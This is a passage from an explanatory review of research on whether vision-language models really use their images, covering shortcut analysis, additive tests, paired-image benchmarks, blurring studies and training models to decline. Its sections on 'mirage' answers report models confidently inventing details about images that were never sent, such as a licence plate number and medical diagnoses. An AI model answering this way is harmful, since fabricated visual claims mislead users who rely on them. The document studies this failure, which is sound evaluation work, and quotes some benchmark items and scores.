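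A small interaction can also mislead. If a model can answer an item from either input alone, that item raises both single-input scores and so reduces the interaction. If the model can't solve the items, all four scores are near chance, so the interaction is small. The Cambrian models' majority vote scored only 25% on MMMU-Pro with normal inputs and 14% with both replaced, so those runs are weak evidence about what MMMU-Pro requires.

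### What the image-only score includes

The name "image only" is slightly misleading, because the paper's examples show that the question changes but the original answer options remain. The 41 points on MMBench therefore come from the image and the options together, and most people would count the options as text. The models would probably need the question much more if they had to write their own answers.

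Models may not always need the question to answer correctly. On TextVQA, they scored 20% when given the image with the wrong question, but about zero with random inputs, which suggests that they wrote free-form answers. If the only writing in a photograph is a shop sign, the name on the sign is a good guess whatever the question was.

Madaan and colleagues also tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on a few mismatched items that included "None" as an option. One item asked for the air temperature on a cold, rainy day and offered "salty", "sour", "sweet" and "none". One response chose "sour", with a confidence of 1.0 out of 1, and described the temperature question as a distraction. On another item, one of the models correctly chose "None" because none of the options was a country. These examples don't show how often the leading models behave this way.

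Madaan and colleagues argue that benchmark builders who tried to remove text-only shortcuts have introduced image-only ones. They show that image-only shortcuts are common in these benchmarks, but not that the attempts to remove text-only shortcuts created them, because they compare different benchmarks rather than the same benchmark before and after filtering. Filtering would increase the share of image-only items even if it created none, because it deletes other items.

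They checked newer and different models on 12 of the 23 benchmarks, with mixed results. On the Chinese version of MMBench, Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model from late 2025, scored 88% with normal inputs and 75% from the image alone, compared with 76% and 68% for the 8-billion-parameter Cambrian model. More than half of the improvement was therefore available without the question. On MMStar, the normal score rose from 46% to 64%, while the image-only score rose only from 34% to 35%. On V\*, which asks about small details in large photographs, the normal score rose from 57% to 83% and neither single-input score improved. The newer model was therefore better at using the two inputs together on MMStar and V\*.

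An image can also give away an answer when a question has no answer options to match it against. Some benchmarks test whether a model declines questions that it can't answer from the image. One of these, TUBench, includes questions made unanswerable by blanking out cells in pictures of tables. He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, used the internal state of Qwen2.5-VL-7B after it had processed only the image to train a small classifier to predict whether a question was answerable. On the table questions, the classifier was right more than 99% of the time, presumably because an empty cell was enough to show that the question was unanswerable. Across all of TUBench, it was right 60.9% of the time.

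He and Chen's other results show that a benchmark can fail a text-only test and pass an image-only one. On MM-UPD, another benchmark of unanswerable questions, a classifier that used only the text was right 90.2% of the time, while one that used only the image was right 54.4% of the time. Benchmark builders who run only one of these tests can miss the shortcut.

### Information that only the combination holds

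Madaan and colleagues distinguish two ways in which an answer can depend on its inputs. The dependence is called uniqueness when a single input determines the answer, and synergy when the inputs together provide information that neither has alone. Their example is judging a speaker's mood from a video. Cheerful words in the transcript may be enough to identify a good mood, but to detect sarcasm a viewer has to notice that the words conflict with the voice or the face.

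Information theory makes this more exact. Let T be the text, V the image and Y the answer, and let I(T; Y) be the information that the text gives about the answer, in bits. One bit is enough to settle a yes/no question whose answers are equally likely. The information from both inputs then splits into four parts:

I(T, V; Y) = shared + unique to text + unique to image + synergy

I(T; Y) = shared + unique to text

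I(V; Y) = shared + unique to image

Shared information is what either input would provide on its own, as when a caption repeats what a diagram shows. Three equations relate the four unknown parts, so in general researchers have to define one part before they can calculate the others.

One simple case that needs no extra definition has two questions, "Is the lamp on?" and "Is the lamp off?", and two photographs of the same lamp, one with it lit and one with it unlit.

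| | Lit lamp | Unlit lamp |
|---|---|---|
| "Is the lamp on?" | Yes | No |
| "Is the lamp off?" | No | Yes |

Each question has the answer "yes" for one photograph and "no" for the other, so the question alone provides no information about the answer. The same is true of each photograph. Together, the two inputs make the answer certain, which provides one bit of information. None of the four parts can be negative, so the shared and unique parts must all be zero and the whole bit is synergy. This pattern is called an exclusive or, because the answer is "yes" when either the question contains the word "off" or the lamp is lit, but not both.

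### The additive test

Madaan and colleagues compare scores from several runs, which is an indirect way to find out whether a model combines its inputs. Hessel and Lee (2020) propose a more direct test in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?* They remove whatever depends on the combination of text and image from the model's score for each possible answer, then check whether accuracy falls.

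A model is additive if its score for an answer is a sum of one number that depends only on the text and another that depends only on the image:

f(t, v) = g(t) + h(v)

In an additive model, a given photograph adds the same amount to the score for "yes" whatever the question is. To find the additive model closest to a real one, Hessel and Lee run the real model on every text in the test set combined with every image, including combinations that don't belong together. The score of item i, with text tᵢ and image vᵢ, then becomes

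additive score = (average score of tᵢ over all images) + (average score of vᵢ over all texts) − (average score over all combinations)

They prove that no other additive model comes closer to the original, measured by the sum of the squared differences over all the combinations.

Suppose a model answers all four combinations in the lamp table correctly, giving a score of +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no".

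| | Lit lamp | Unlit lamp | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is the lamp on?" | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| "Is the lamp off?" | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Column average | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The additive score is 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 in every cell, which favors neither "yes" nor "no". Accuracy therefore falls from the model's 100% to 50%, which is chance, so all of the model's success came from combining the two inputs.

The test can also miss a real need for both. Suppose that an alarm should sound only if a written report mentions smoke and a camera image shows flames. A perfect model scores +1 when both are present and −1 otherwise. The average is 0 for a report that mentions smoke and −1 for one that doesn't. The averages for images with and without flames are also 0 and −1, and the overall average is −0.5. The additive scores are then

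both: 0 + 0 + 0.5 = +0.5

only one: 0 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5

neither: −1 − 1 + 0.5 = −1.5

Every sign is still correct, so accuracy stays at 100%. But a model given only the report could not predict when the alarm should sound. An additive model can add up the evidence from the two sources and act when there is enough. It can't handle cases where the question changes what the picture means for the answer, as with the lamp. A drop in accuracy is therefore good evidence that a model combines its inputs, but the absence of a drop does not prove that one input is enough.

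An additive model can follow most simple rules exactly, including the alarm rule. Hessel and Lee note that with one yes/no fact in the text and one in the image, there are 16 possible rules for a yes/no answer, and additive models can follow 14 of them exactly, all but the exclusive or and its opposite. They also sampled more than 5 million random rules with three facts on each side, and an additive model could not follow any of them exactly.

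### What the additive test found

Hessel and Lee first tried the test on a task they built to require combining inputs, where the answer depends on whether two lists of numbers point in a similar direction. A small neural network scored 99.0%, while its additive version scored 53.8%, close to guessing. They then tested LXMERT, a strong model at the time, on two benchmarks whose builders had balanced the answers to make the image necessary.

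| Benchmark | LXMERT | Its additive version | Always the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA v2 | 70.3% | 40.5% | 23.4% |
| GQA | 60.3% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

The additive versions did about as well as simple text-only models, which score 44.3% and 41.1% on the full test sets. LXMERT's lead over them must have come largely from combining the question with the picture.

The results were very different on seven tasks that used posts from Instagram, Twitter and Reddit, which nobody had balanced in this way. One task was to classify the sentiment of tweets with pictures. A simple additive model scored 76.1%, and a more flexible model, which could combine text and image, scored 80.9%. The additive version of the flexible model scored 80.7%, so almost all of the 4.8-point gain came from better use of the text and the image separately, although researchers would usually credit it to the combination.

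Removing the combination made almost no difference on six of the seven tasks. On the seventh, which is about how a tweet's text and picture relate, the score fell from 53.4 to 51.0.

Hessel and Lee offer several explanations, including that the tasks don't require combining the inputs, that models need more data to learn to combine them, and that the models processed each input too poorly to find the connections. The test can't distinguish between these explanations because it measures one model on one dataset, not the task.

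It is also hard to apply to current models. A test set of N items takes N² runs, so 500 items take 250,000. The method also needs a score for every answer on a list shared by all items. LXMERT had such a list, with about 3,100 answers for VQA v2. Current models write their answers freely or choose from options that change with each question, and averaging the scores of option B over unrelated questions would be meaningless. In *Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models*, Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues object more generally that existing measures of interaction handle only two kinds of input, need labelled data and depend on how well the model performs.

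### One question, two images

Benchmark builders can avoid these difficulties by choosing items that a model can't solve from the text or the image alone. The best-known early attempt is the second version of the VQA dataset, in which Goyal and colleagues gave most questions a second, similar photograph with a different answer. Workers had to choose photographs for which the question still made sense, and ten other people then answered it. The dataset grew to about 1.1 million question-image pairs.

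The pairs weakened the text shortcuts without removing them. A model that used only the question scored 48.2% on the original validation questions and 41.4% on the balanced ones. In about 9% of cases, the most common answer was the same for the new photograph as for the old one, because people disagreed or a worker had made a mistake.

Pairs also allow a stricter score. Let a₁ be 1 if the model answers the first pair's question correctly for one image and 0 if it doesn't, let b₁ be the same for the other image, and so on for all N pairs. Then

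pair accuracy = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a_N b_N) / N

so a pair counts only if both answers are right.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 yes/no questions, each with one image for which the answer is "yes" and one for which it is "no". A model that ignores the images and always answers "yes" gets 100 of the 200 items right, or 50%. Its pair accuracy, the share of questions it answers correctly for both images, is zero. Any model that gives each question the same answer for both images gets the same scores, however well it knows which answers are common. A model that guesses at random on every item gets about a quarter of the pairs right, so pair accuracy also has a chance level. With k options and independent random guesses, that level is 1/k².

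If a model's accuracy on single items is A, its pair accuracy must be between 2A − 1 and A. It is 2A − 1 if the model never gets both images in a pair wrong, and A if it always gets both right or both wrong. A model with 75% accuracy on single items can therefore have a pair accuracy from 50% to 75%. If the result is near 50%, most of the model's mistakes are in pairs where it got one image right and the other wrong.

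Goyal and colleagues found that one of the leading models of 2016 rarely answered correctly for both images in a pair. After training on the original dataset, it did so for 13.5% of pairs and gave the same answer to both images in 59.9%. After training on the balanced dataset, those figures were 17.7% and 49.4%. Its ordinary score after balanced training was 54.6%, which gave little idea of how rarely it could tell two similar photographs apart.

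Ma and colleagues tested LLaVA on 48 pairs of photographs. In each pair, the same claim about left and right was true of one image and false of the other. LLaVA scored between 49.7% and 50.3% across four wordings of the claim. A model that always agrees, or one that guesses, would also score about 50%. To tell these apart, Ma and colleagues also suggest giving a model two opposite claims about one image and counting how often it answers both correctly, both wrongly, "yes" to both or "no" to both. The 48 pairs are a small sample and cover only one kind of spatial relation.

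### Moving one point on a plot

With photographs, the two images in a pair differ in many ways besides the answer. Ye and colleagues avoided this by drawing the images with a program. One of their images is a coordinate plot with eight labelled points, and the lowest, K8, is at (−1, −1). The question asks for the x-coordinate of the point with the smallest y-coordinate, so the answer is −1. The other image in the pair differs only in that K8 is at (6, −1), which makes the answer 6.

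This item needs the question as well as the image because the plot contains sixteen coordinates and there are no answer options to indicate which one the question is about. Answering from the image alone, which worked on MMBench, would rarely work here unless every question in the test asked about the lowest point and the model had learned to expect that.

Ye and colleagues ask for the same coordinate with three levels of help. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on new scenes with 20 points, before any further training. (They also use such scenes to train models, with and without the images.)

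| Level | Help the model gets | What it still has to do | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cued readout | The question names K8, and an arrow in the plot points to it | Read the coordinate | 61.0% |
| Find-and-bind | The question names K8 | Find K8 in the plot, then read the coordinate | 62.0% |
| Discovery | The question gives only the relation, "the point with the smallest y-coordinate" | Work out which point it is, then read the coordinate | 42.5% |

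The arrow made no difference to the score, so finding a named point was not the problem. Having to work out which point was meant lowered the score by almost 20 points. The levels separate steps that a single accuracy figure combines. The scene and the correct answer are the same at every level, so they can't explain the differences in score.

The pairs also include changes other than moving the target. In some, a different point becomes the lowest, so the model has to switch targets. In others, the image changes but the answer stays the same, which catches a model that has learned to give a new answer whenever the picture looks different. These pairs need to be scored differently, since a model that always gives the same answer to both images would do well on them.

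Ye and colleagues built a separate set of 600 pairs to measure pair accuracy. The named-point questions on which Gemma 3 scored zero without images come from this set. With the images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B got both answers right in 76.8% of the pairs, and the 3-billion-parameter version did so in 45.5%.

### Two questions and two images

A pair with one question and two images tests whether the image is needed, but not whether the question is. If the question is "What animal is this?" and the photographs show a cat and a dog, a model can answer correctly without reading the question, by naming the most prominent thing in each picture. *NaturalBench* tests both with groups of two photographs and two questions, in which changing either the photograph or the question changes the answer.

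These groups have the same structure as the lamp table. A model that adds separate contributions from the text and the image can't get all four answers right, and the proof is short. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" for question 1 with image 1 and for question 2 with image 2, and "no" for the other two combinations. The model needs a positive score for "yes" and a negative one for "no":

g(1) + h(1) > 0 and g(2) + h(2) > 0

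g(1) + h(2) < 0 and g(2) + h(1) < 0

Adding the two conditions on the first line gives g(1) + g(2) + h(1) + h(2) > 0. Adding the two on the second line makes the same sum less than zero, so the four conditions can't all hold. Getting all four answers in a group right is therefore evidence that the model combined the inputs, although random guessing also gets 6.3% of groups right.

The benchmark's main set has 7,600 combinations of question and image in English. Three people also answered the questions, to provide a human score.

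| | Single items | Both images right | Both questions right | All four right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 6.3% |
| GPT-4o | 81.6% | 64.4% | 66.4% | 39.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 67.5% | 68.8% | 47.3% |
| OpenAI o3 | 86.1% | 73.4% | 75.0% | 55.1% |
| People | 97.5% | 94.6% | 95.0% | 92.1% |

These models are from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do much better, but the way they fail is still informative. o3 answered 86.1% of single items correctly, so its pair accuracy had to be at least 2 × 86.1 − 100 = 72.2%. It was 73.4%, which means o3 got both images wrong for only about 1% of the questions and exactly one wrong for about 25%. Each question has only two possible answers, and the correct answer differs between its two photographs, so o3 gave the same answer to both photographs for about a quarter of the questions.

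A model that gives the same answer for both photographs may still have detected a difference between them. Some models report how probable they consider each answer, and NaturalBench used these probabilities to adjust the threshold for each group so that the model had to split its answers evenly. GPT-4o's score on whole groups rose from 40.5% to 75.6%, and its pair accuracy rose from 65.0% to 94.0%. It usually gave an answer a higher probability for the photograph where that answer was correct, but its preference for answers such as "yes" was strong enough to hide this. The adjustment relies on knowing that the answers differ, which nobody would know in ordinary use, so the higher scores don't describe what a user would get.

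NaturalBench's design also prevents a text-only model from beating chance by training on part of the test. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 on half of each benchmark, without images, and tested it on the other half. It scored far above chance on six earlier benchmarks, sometimes matching a small vision-language model trained with the images, but stayed at chance on NaturalBench.

### The price of pairs

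Balanced pairs take a lot of work. Workers found no second photograph for 22% of VQA questions, or about 135,000. GQA discarded more than 90% of the questions collected to balance its answers. NaturalBench automated most of the search by finding photographs whose captions two older models mixed up, then having ChatGPT write questions to tell the photographs apart. People still had to check the results. They cut about 2,000 pairs of photographs from one source to 1,200, because in the rest a single caption fitted both images. Two annotators then had to agree on every answer.

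The search also affects what the benchmark covers. VQA v2 lacks pairs for questions like the one about the banana. NaturalBench contains photographs that older models confused, so its scores measure performance on similar scenes chosen to be hard to tell apart, not on photographs in general.

Drawing the images with a program gives much more control, but the controls can still fail. Before using a set of scenes, Ye and colleagues required the task to be neither trivial nor impossible for the untrained model, discovery to be harder than the two levels with more help, and accuracy without the image to be zero. They also required that a written caption not be enough to answer the question, and that simple classifiers be unable to use clues such as file size to distinguish the two images in a pair. Only one of their six sets, the 20-point scenes from their final test, met all five conditions.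 On new scenes with eight points, the model scored 58.5% with the image and 57.0% with a caption written by a larger model that hadn't seen the question. A caption can list eight points, so a model with a good caption hardly needs the image.

Ye and colleagues call their plots a deliberate testbed and leave natural images for later work. Some exam questions would be easy to convert. When the drawing in the triangle problem gives the length of BC, changing the label from 8 cm to 2.5 cm changes the answer from 5 cm to 3.25 cm. Pairing each drawing with two values of AB in the text would make a group of four. Medical images are harder to convert, because nobody can image the same patient with and without a disease on the same day. An X-ray of a second patient would also reflect differences in age, build and equipment, and a model could use any of those to choose its answer.

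## Whether a model uses the image it is given

A well-designed pair of items makes the image necessary, but most training questions do not. A model can train on millions of questions with pictures, score well, and still rely on the pictures less than its developers assume. This is partly because training often penalizes a model very little for ignoring the image.

### What ignoring the image costs in training

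In most training, a model receives an image, a question and the correct answer, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make that answer more probable. It does this by reducing the loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is zero if the model gives the correct answer a probability of 100%, and one bit if it gives 50%.

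Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, compare two ideal models trained on the same data. One uses the question Q and the image V, and gives every answer A its true probability in the light of both. The other ignores the image and gives every answer its true probability in the light of the question alone, which is the best that any model can do without the image. Their losses are H(A | Q, V) and H(A | Q), where H is the average uncertainty that remains about the answer. The difference is

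loss without the image − loss with the image = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

I(A; V | Q) is the information that the image adds when the question is already known. In the breakdown used earlier for the lamp photographs, it equals the information unique to the image plus the synergy.

Suppose that a training set asks "Is the lamp on?" about many photographs, and that the lamp is lit in 95% of them. A model that reads the photographs perfectly has a loss of zero. A model that ignores them and always gives "yes" a probability of 95% has a loss of

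−0.95 × log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 × log₂ 0.05 = 0.29 bits

and is right 95% of the time. If half of the lamps were lit, ignoring the photographs would cost a full bit. If 99% were lit, it would cost only 0.08 bits. Lamp questions would also be a small part of a real training set. If they made up a tenth of it and the wording settled all the other questions, the two models' losses would differ by only 0.029 bits.

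The loss is still lower for a model that reads the image whenever the difference is above zero, so the formula alone doesn't explain why training would stop short of that model. Ahmed and colleagues add that the language component predicts well from wording at the start because it has already trained on a huge amount of text. They argue that once the wording accounts for most answers, training does little to improve the use of the image. This hypothesis is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the formula. The formula does suggest that neglect should be worst on questions whose wording usually gives the answer away.

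Nobody knows how large I(A; V | Q) is for the data behind a commercial model. Ahmed and colleagues provide a rough indication by measuring how much the image raised accuracy on questions from ten areas, including X-rays, documents and video frames. The increase ranged from 1.2 to 77.3 points, depending on the area.

Training also leaves out a whole class of inputs. Each question comes with an image that it is about, so the loss is the same whatever the model does when the image is blank or belongs to another question. Ahmed and colleagues assume that a model fills this gap by averaging over the images that usually accompany such a question:

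p(answer | question, no image) ≈ average of p(answer | question, image) over the likely images

A model that ignores the image and was trained mostly on photographs of lit lamps would answer "yes" when asked whether a lamp is lit, even if it were given no photograph.

### Reinforcement learning without images

Many developers follow this training with reinforcement learning. Ye and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B for 100 steps in four versions that differed only in what came with each problem, and ran each version three times. The version without images raised the model's image gain on geometry problems. The table gives the gains in percentage points over the model before these 100 steps.

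| What came with each training problem | Gain when tested with diagrams | Share of the real-diagram gain | Gain when tested without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its real diagram | +23.8 | 100% | +3.6 |
| Text derived from the diagram | +17.1 | 72% | +3.7 |
| Nothing | +13.7 | 57% | +4.4 |
| A plain grey canvas | +12.5 | 52% | +3.2 |

Training on grey canvases produced about half of the gain, and 78% of it (95% range 64% to 92%) for the 7-billion-parameter version of the model. The gain almost disappeared when the test problems had no diagrams, so the model needed images during testing to show the improvement, even though it had improved without them in training.

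The model may have become better at reasoning from what it could already see, or only at formatting its answers. Ye and colleagues tested the second explanation on the 497 problems where their program could already extract an answer from the untrained model's response. Training on grey canvases still produced 51% of the gain on these problems, so formatting can't be the main cause.

Ye and colleagues also measured separate visual skills. Training with real diagrams made the model 14.3 points better at reading a value at a marked place, and training on grey canvases made it 13.8 points better. Neither made it noticeably better at finding a named point on a plot. When they trained with real diagrams for 400 steps and updated the vision component too, the benchmark score rose from 17.5% to 43.6% in one run and 45.3% in the other, but pair accuracy at finding named points fell from 45.5% to 40.7%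 and 41.3%.

The results were different when the training questions required the image. Ye and colleagues trained the 7B model on their coordinate plots, with questions that give a relation but not the point's name. Accuracy on the 20-point plots, which are denser than any in the training, rose from 42.5% to 74.0% after 30 steps and to 87.5% after 100. Training on grey canvases for 30 steps produced essentially no gain in any of four runs. When the model was trained on the real plots with captions that contained the answers, it earned rewards about as often as it did without captions. But when tested on the plots alone, it gained only 12.0 points, compared with 32.3 after training without captions.

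These results come from two fairly small models of one family and from computer-drawn plots, so they may not carry over to photographs or to much larger models. The remedy also limited improvement on ordinary questions. When a third of the training questions were about the plots, the 7B model scored 51.9% on ordinary questions, about the same as before training, whereas training on ordinary questions alone raised its score to 54.8%.

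### Blurring what the question asks about

To find out whether a finished model relies on an image, researchers can change the image and see whether the answer changes. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, did this with six open models. For each item, software picks out the main noun in the question, finds that object in the image and blurs only that region. The measure compares the probabilities that the model gives to each possible next token before the blur (p) and after it (q):

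sensitivity = sum over all tokens of p × log(p / q)

If the blur has no effect, the sensitivity is zero. Zhang counts an item as insensitive when the value is below 0.05. If the blur lowers a model's probability of "yes" from 90% to 85%, and "no" is the only other answer, the sensitivity is about 0.01.

By this measure, between 40% and 97% of items were insensitive, depending on the model and the benchmark. The three benchmarks were POPE, which asks whether an object is in a photograph; MMVP, which uses pairs of similar-looking images; and HallusionBench, which includes illusions and charts. The models were using their images, but often not the part that the question was about. In a check on 200 items with Qwen3-VL-8B, only 6% were insensitive to blurring the whole image, while 41.5% were insensitive to blurring only the relevant region.

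Zhang then took 83 items that were insensitive for Qwen3-VL-8B and examined each model's vision component, the part that turns the image into visual tokens. A simple classifier given only this component's output distinguished blurred images from originals with 72% to 79% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. On the same items, blurring changed the models' most probable next token in only 2% to 11% of cases. Zhang concludes that the vision component's output reflects the change but the language component fails to use it.

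How often a classifier detects blur and how often a model changes its answer when an image is blurred are different measures. The classifier only has to detect that something is blurry. A model may still recognise a blurred dog, in which case it ought to keep its answer. The surroundings may also be enough, as when a plate and a fork suggest a table. Keeping an answer is wrong only if the change to the image also changes the correct answer, and blurring doesn't.

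Insensitivity to the image depends partly on the item. Models from different families tended to be insensitive on the same items, with an average rank correlation of 0.40 between pairs of models. Insensitivity does not always go with more errors. On POPE, Qwen3-VL-8B's error rate was 10.5% on the fifth of items where it was least sensitive and 0% on the fifth where it was most sensitive. On MMVP, the rates were 15.0% and 25.0%.

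### Answers that survive every blur

Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, blurred whole images in seven steps, until even the outlines of objects disappeared. They tested three open models with 3 or 7 billion parameters on twelve benchmarks, and counted an answer as unchanged only if it stayed the same at every step. 32.2% of answers from Qwen2.5-VL-3B were unchanged, compared with 28.7% from the 7B version and 48.1% from LLaVA-v1.6-7B.

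The strict rule is meant to exclude luck, since a model guessing yes or no at random would match its first answer seven times in a row less than 1% of the time. But a model that can't make out an image may answer out of fixed habit instead. If it says "no" whenever it sees nothing recognisable, all its original "no" answers will stay the same, including those it based on a careful reading of the sharp image.

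On RePOPE, a version of POPE with corrected labels, overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8% at the strongest blur, while the answers that never changed were 93.3% correct. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that benchmarks reward answers that are insensitive to visual detail. The 93.3% is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because an unchanged answer is the one the model gave to the sharp image. The figure is therefore the model's original accuracy on those items, and it would be close to 92.7% for almost any large group of items. The share of answers that stayed the same and the fall in overall accuracy are more informative. Averaged over the twelve benchmarks, accuracy fell by 22.8, 28.4 and 12.4 points for the three models, so the sharp images helped all of them.

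LLaVA lost the least accuracy and changed the fewest answers. This could reflect robustness to poor images, but it could equally mean that the model depended less on the images to begin with. Written answers sometimes hint at which explanation is right. Asked what some cows were eating, the 7B Qwen model answered "hay" at every level of blur, though the correct answer was grains. As the blur increased, its explanation shifted from what was visible to the general knowledge that cows eat hay.

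### Replacing the object

A stronger test changes the image so that the old answer becomes wrong. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) took POPE items where the object asked about is in the photograph, so the answer is "yes". They blacked out the object's exact shape, blacked out a box around it, or had Gemini 3 replace it with something unrelated. The table shows how often six open models still answered "yes".

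| Model | Original | Shape blacked out | Box blacked out | Object replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97% | 87% | 71% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96% | 83% | 59% | 50% |
| InternVL3-8B | 97% | 80% | 57% | 37% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 90% | 74% | 35% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99% | 94% | 84% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93% | 75% | 44% | 27% |

The black shapes are weak evidence because a baseball glove is still recognizable from its outline. After a replacement, the correct answer should always be "no", but the models said "yes" 27% to 63% of the time, which is the clearest sign in these studies that models can miss a change that matters. Some of the "yes" answers may be right, though, if the photograph contained a second object of the same kind or the editing left part of the first one behind.

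Lan and colleagues also tracked the models' preference for "yes", measured as log p(yes) − log p(no). This preference shrank after every kind of change to the images, even though many answers stayed the same. So the changes affected the models, but often not enough to change the answer, and accuracy only reflects changed answers.

The models scored 50% to 57% on POPE without any image, which is close to guessing, so the paper's heading "Vision is not Needed" goes too far. With three quarters of the image blacked out, they still scored 76% to 81%, which suggests that a rough impression of the scene is often enough for this benchmark.

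In another run, Lan and colleagues added "unknown" as a possible answer. Without an image, InternVL3-8B chose it 11% of the time and the other six models almost never did. When heavy noise covered the image, Gemma-3-12B chose "unknown" 78% of the time and Qwen3-VL-32B 81%. These two models can therefore decline to answer when noise hides the image, but they almost never do so when there is no image.

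### Where the image loses its influence

Zhou and colleagues also looked for the point inside a model where visual evidence stops affecting the answer. They used 197 pairs of pictures, one normal and one edited to change a familiar number, such as an ostrich with two legs and the same ostrich with three. Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly in 138 of the normal pictures and only 6 of the edited ones. In 131 of the 138 pairs where it counted the normal picture correctly, it gave the same number for the edited picture.

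A language model processes its input in a stack of layers, each passing an updated set of numbers to the next. Zhou and colleagues trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the count from the numbers at each layer. In about half of the cases where the 3B model gave the familiar count, a probe at some intermediate layer gave the true count a probability above 50%. For the 7B model, this happened in 62.5% of such cases. Later layers favoured the familiar count.

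A probe shows that the model contains the information, but not that the model uses it. The researchers therefore ran the 3B model on a normal picture and, at a single layer, inserted the activations from its run on the edited picture. Doing this in the early and middle layers barely changed the model's preference between the two counts. The effect began around layers 21 to 23 of 36 and more than tripled at layer 27. They conclude that the visual evidence is available early but influences the answer only late, when learned expectations tend to outweigh it.

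Some of this pattern would appear in almost any network, because a change near the end leaves few layers to undo it. The numbers were also replaced only at the last token of the prompt, so the later layers could still draw on the original picture through the other tokens. The insertion test covers only the smallest of the three models, so it gives no direct evidence about the other two.

### Answers about images that nobody sent

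Removing the image tests whether a model detects that it is missing. A mirage answer describes or relies on the missing image without expressing doubt. Asadi and colleagues measured the rate of mirage answers on Phantom-0, a set of 200 open-ended questions about images in 20 categories, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?". They sent the questions with no image or other instructions. GPT-5 then judged the responses, counting as a mirage any that neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed uncertainty.

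The tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic gave mirage answers more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers added the instruction "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data", most models' rates rose to between 90% and 100%. Evaluators often use such instructions because they improve accuracy when an image is present.

The invented details were often very specific. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas licence plate reading "BYR 3342" and a crowd of ninety-eight people. When asked about the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

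The rates depend on how the question is submitted. Models noticed the missing image more often in the companies' own chat applications than through the programming interfaces that evaluators use, but adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" brought the rates in the applications back up. The prompts in a separate test included the same false line, and Gemini 3 Pro gave diagnoses for missing medical images 200 times in each of five categories. Common diagnoses included heart attack and melanoma. This test shows what the model does when it is told that an image is attached, which happens when an upload fails, but not how often it would invent a disease without being told that.

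Newer models also answer questions when the image is missing or wrong. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, on about 19,000 inputs. A quarter of the inputs paired a question with its own image, and the rest paired it with a black image, an unrelated image of the same kind, or an image of a different kind. The models answered when they should have declined on 57.3% to 75.0% of all inputs, which is 76% to 100% of the inputs without the right image.

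### Why a fluent explanation is weak evidence

A detailed explanation doesn't show that a model examined the image, though people often take it as a sign that it did. In the runs without images, Asadi and colleagues found that models often described an image that would support their chosen answer, and that these descriptions looked no different from ones written with a real image. A correct answer doesn't show that the model examined the image either, because a model can reach the right answer from the text and then describe an image to match.

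The weight of an explanation as evidence can be put in numbers:

odds that the model used the image, after reading the explanation = odds before × P(fluent description | image used) / P(fluent description | image not used)

If a model always writes a fluent description when it uses the image, and does so 90% of the time when it doesn't, the likelihood ratio is 1/0.9, or about 1.1. A reader who thought there was a 50% chance that the model used the image would raise that to about 53% after seeing a fluent description. This is only an illustration, because the 90% comes from runs with no image, and a model might behave differently when it has an image and ignores it.

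Details that the reader can check are much better evidence. A model that correctly reports the letters and digits on a licence plate almost certainly read them, because the chance of guessing them is tiny. But a correct detail doesn't prove that the model's answer depended on it.

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked inside models for signs of mirage-like responses. They labelled a response to a question with its image as mirage-like if the same model gave the same answer, in similar words, without the image, and as not mirage-like if the model said, without the image, that it needed one. They then used simple classifiers to predict the label from the model's internal activations while it had the image. On matched pairs of near-identical questions, the classifiers were right 57% to 75% of the time in one part of the two models, where guessing would score 50%.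 A classifier based only on the words of the responses scored between 45% and 67%.

The labels' main weakness is that they also count a model as mirage-like if it used the image but would have reached the same answer without it. The best classifiers, which compared the model's internal numbers with and without the image, were right up to 98% of the time. That isn't surprising, since the labels come from comparing the same two runs.

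Ben-Levi and colleagues hypothesize that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from the text and ignores the image. In the other, it answers from something like an imagined picture. They point to VQA-RAD, the radiology benchmark, where 98% of the mirage-like responses were to questions that another model judged impossible to answer without the image. On MMMU-Pro the figure was 58%. They describe this evidence as correlational. If they are right, rewriting questions to remove text cues would reduce only the first kind.

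### Training a model to decline

If models answer questions without an image because their training never included such questions, adding them to training should help. Ahmed and colleagues tried this in a method called TIDE. They paired each training question in turn with its correct image, a black image, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image of another kind, and trained the model to decline unless the image was correct. An earlier stage trained the connection between the vision and language components to tell a question's correct image from wrong ones.

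They applied the method to ten open models, some of them several times with different random seeds, for a total of 15 trained versions. The test had 1,000 new questions, each in the same four forms. A judge model, GPT-5.5, read the question, the response and a written caption of the image. The models gave mirage answers to between 45.0% and 88.2% of the invalid inputs before training, and to between 2.9% and 18.1% after.

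Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which they trained four times, shows where the improvement came from:

| Input | Result | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black image | Mirage answer | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong image of another kind | Mirage answer | 23.7% | 3.5% |
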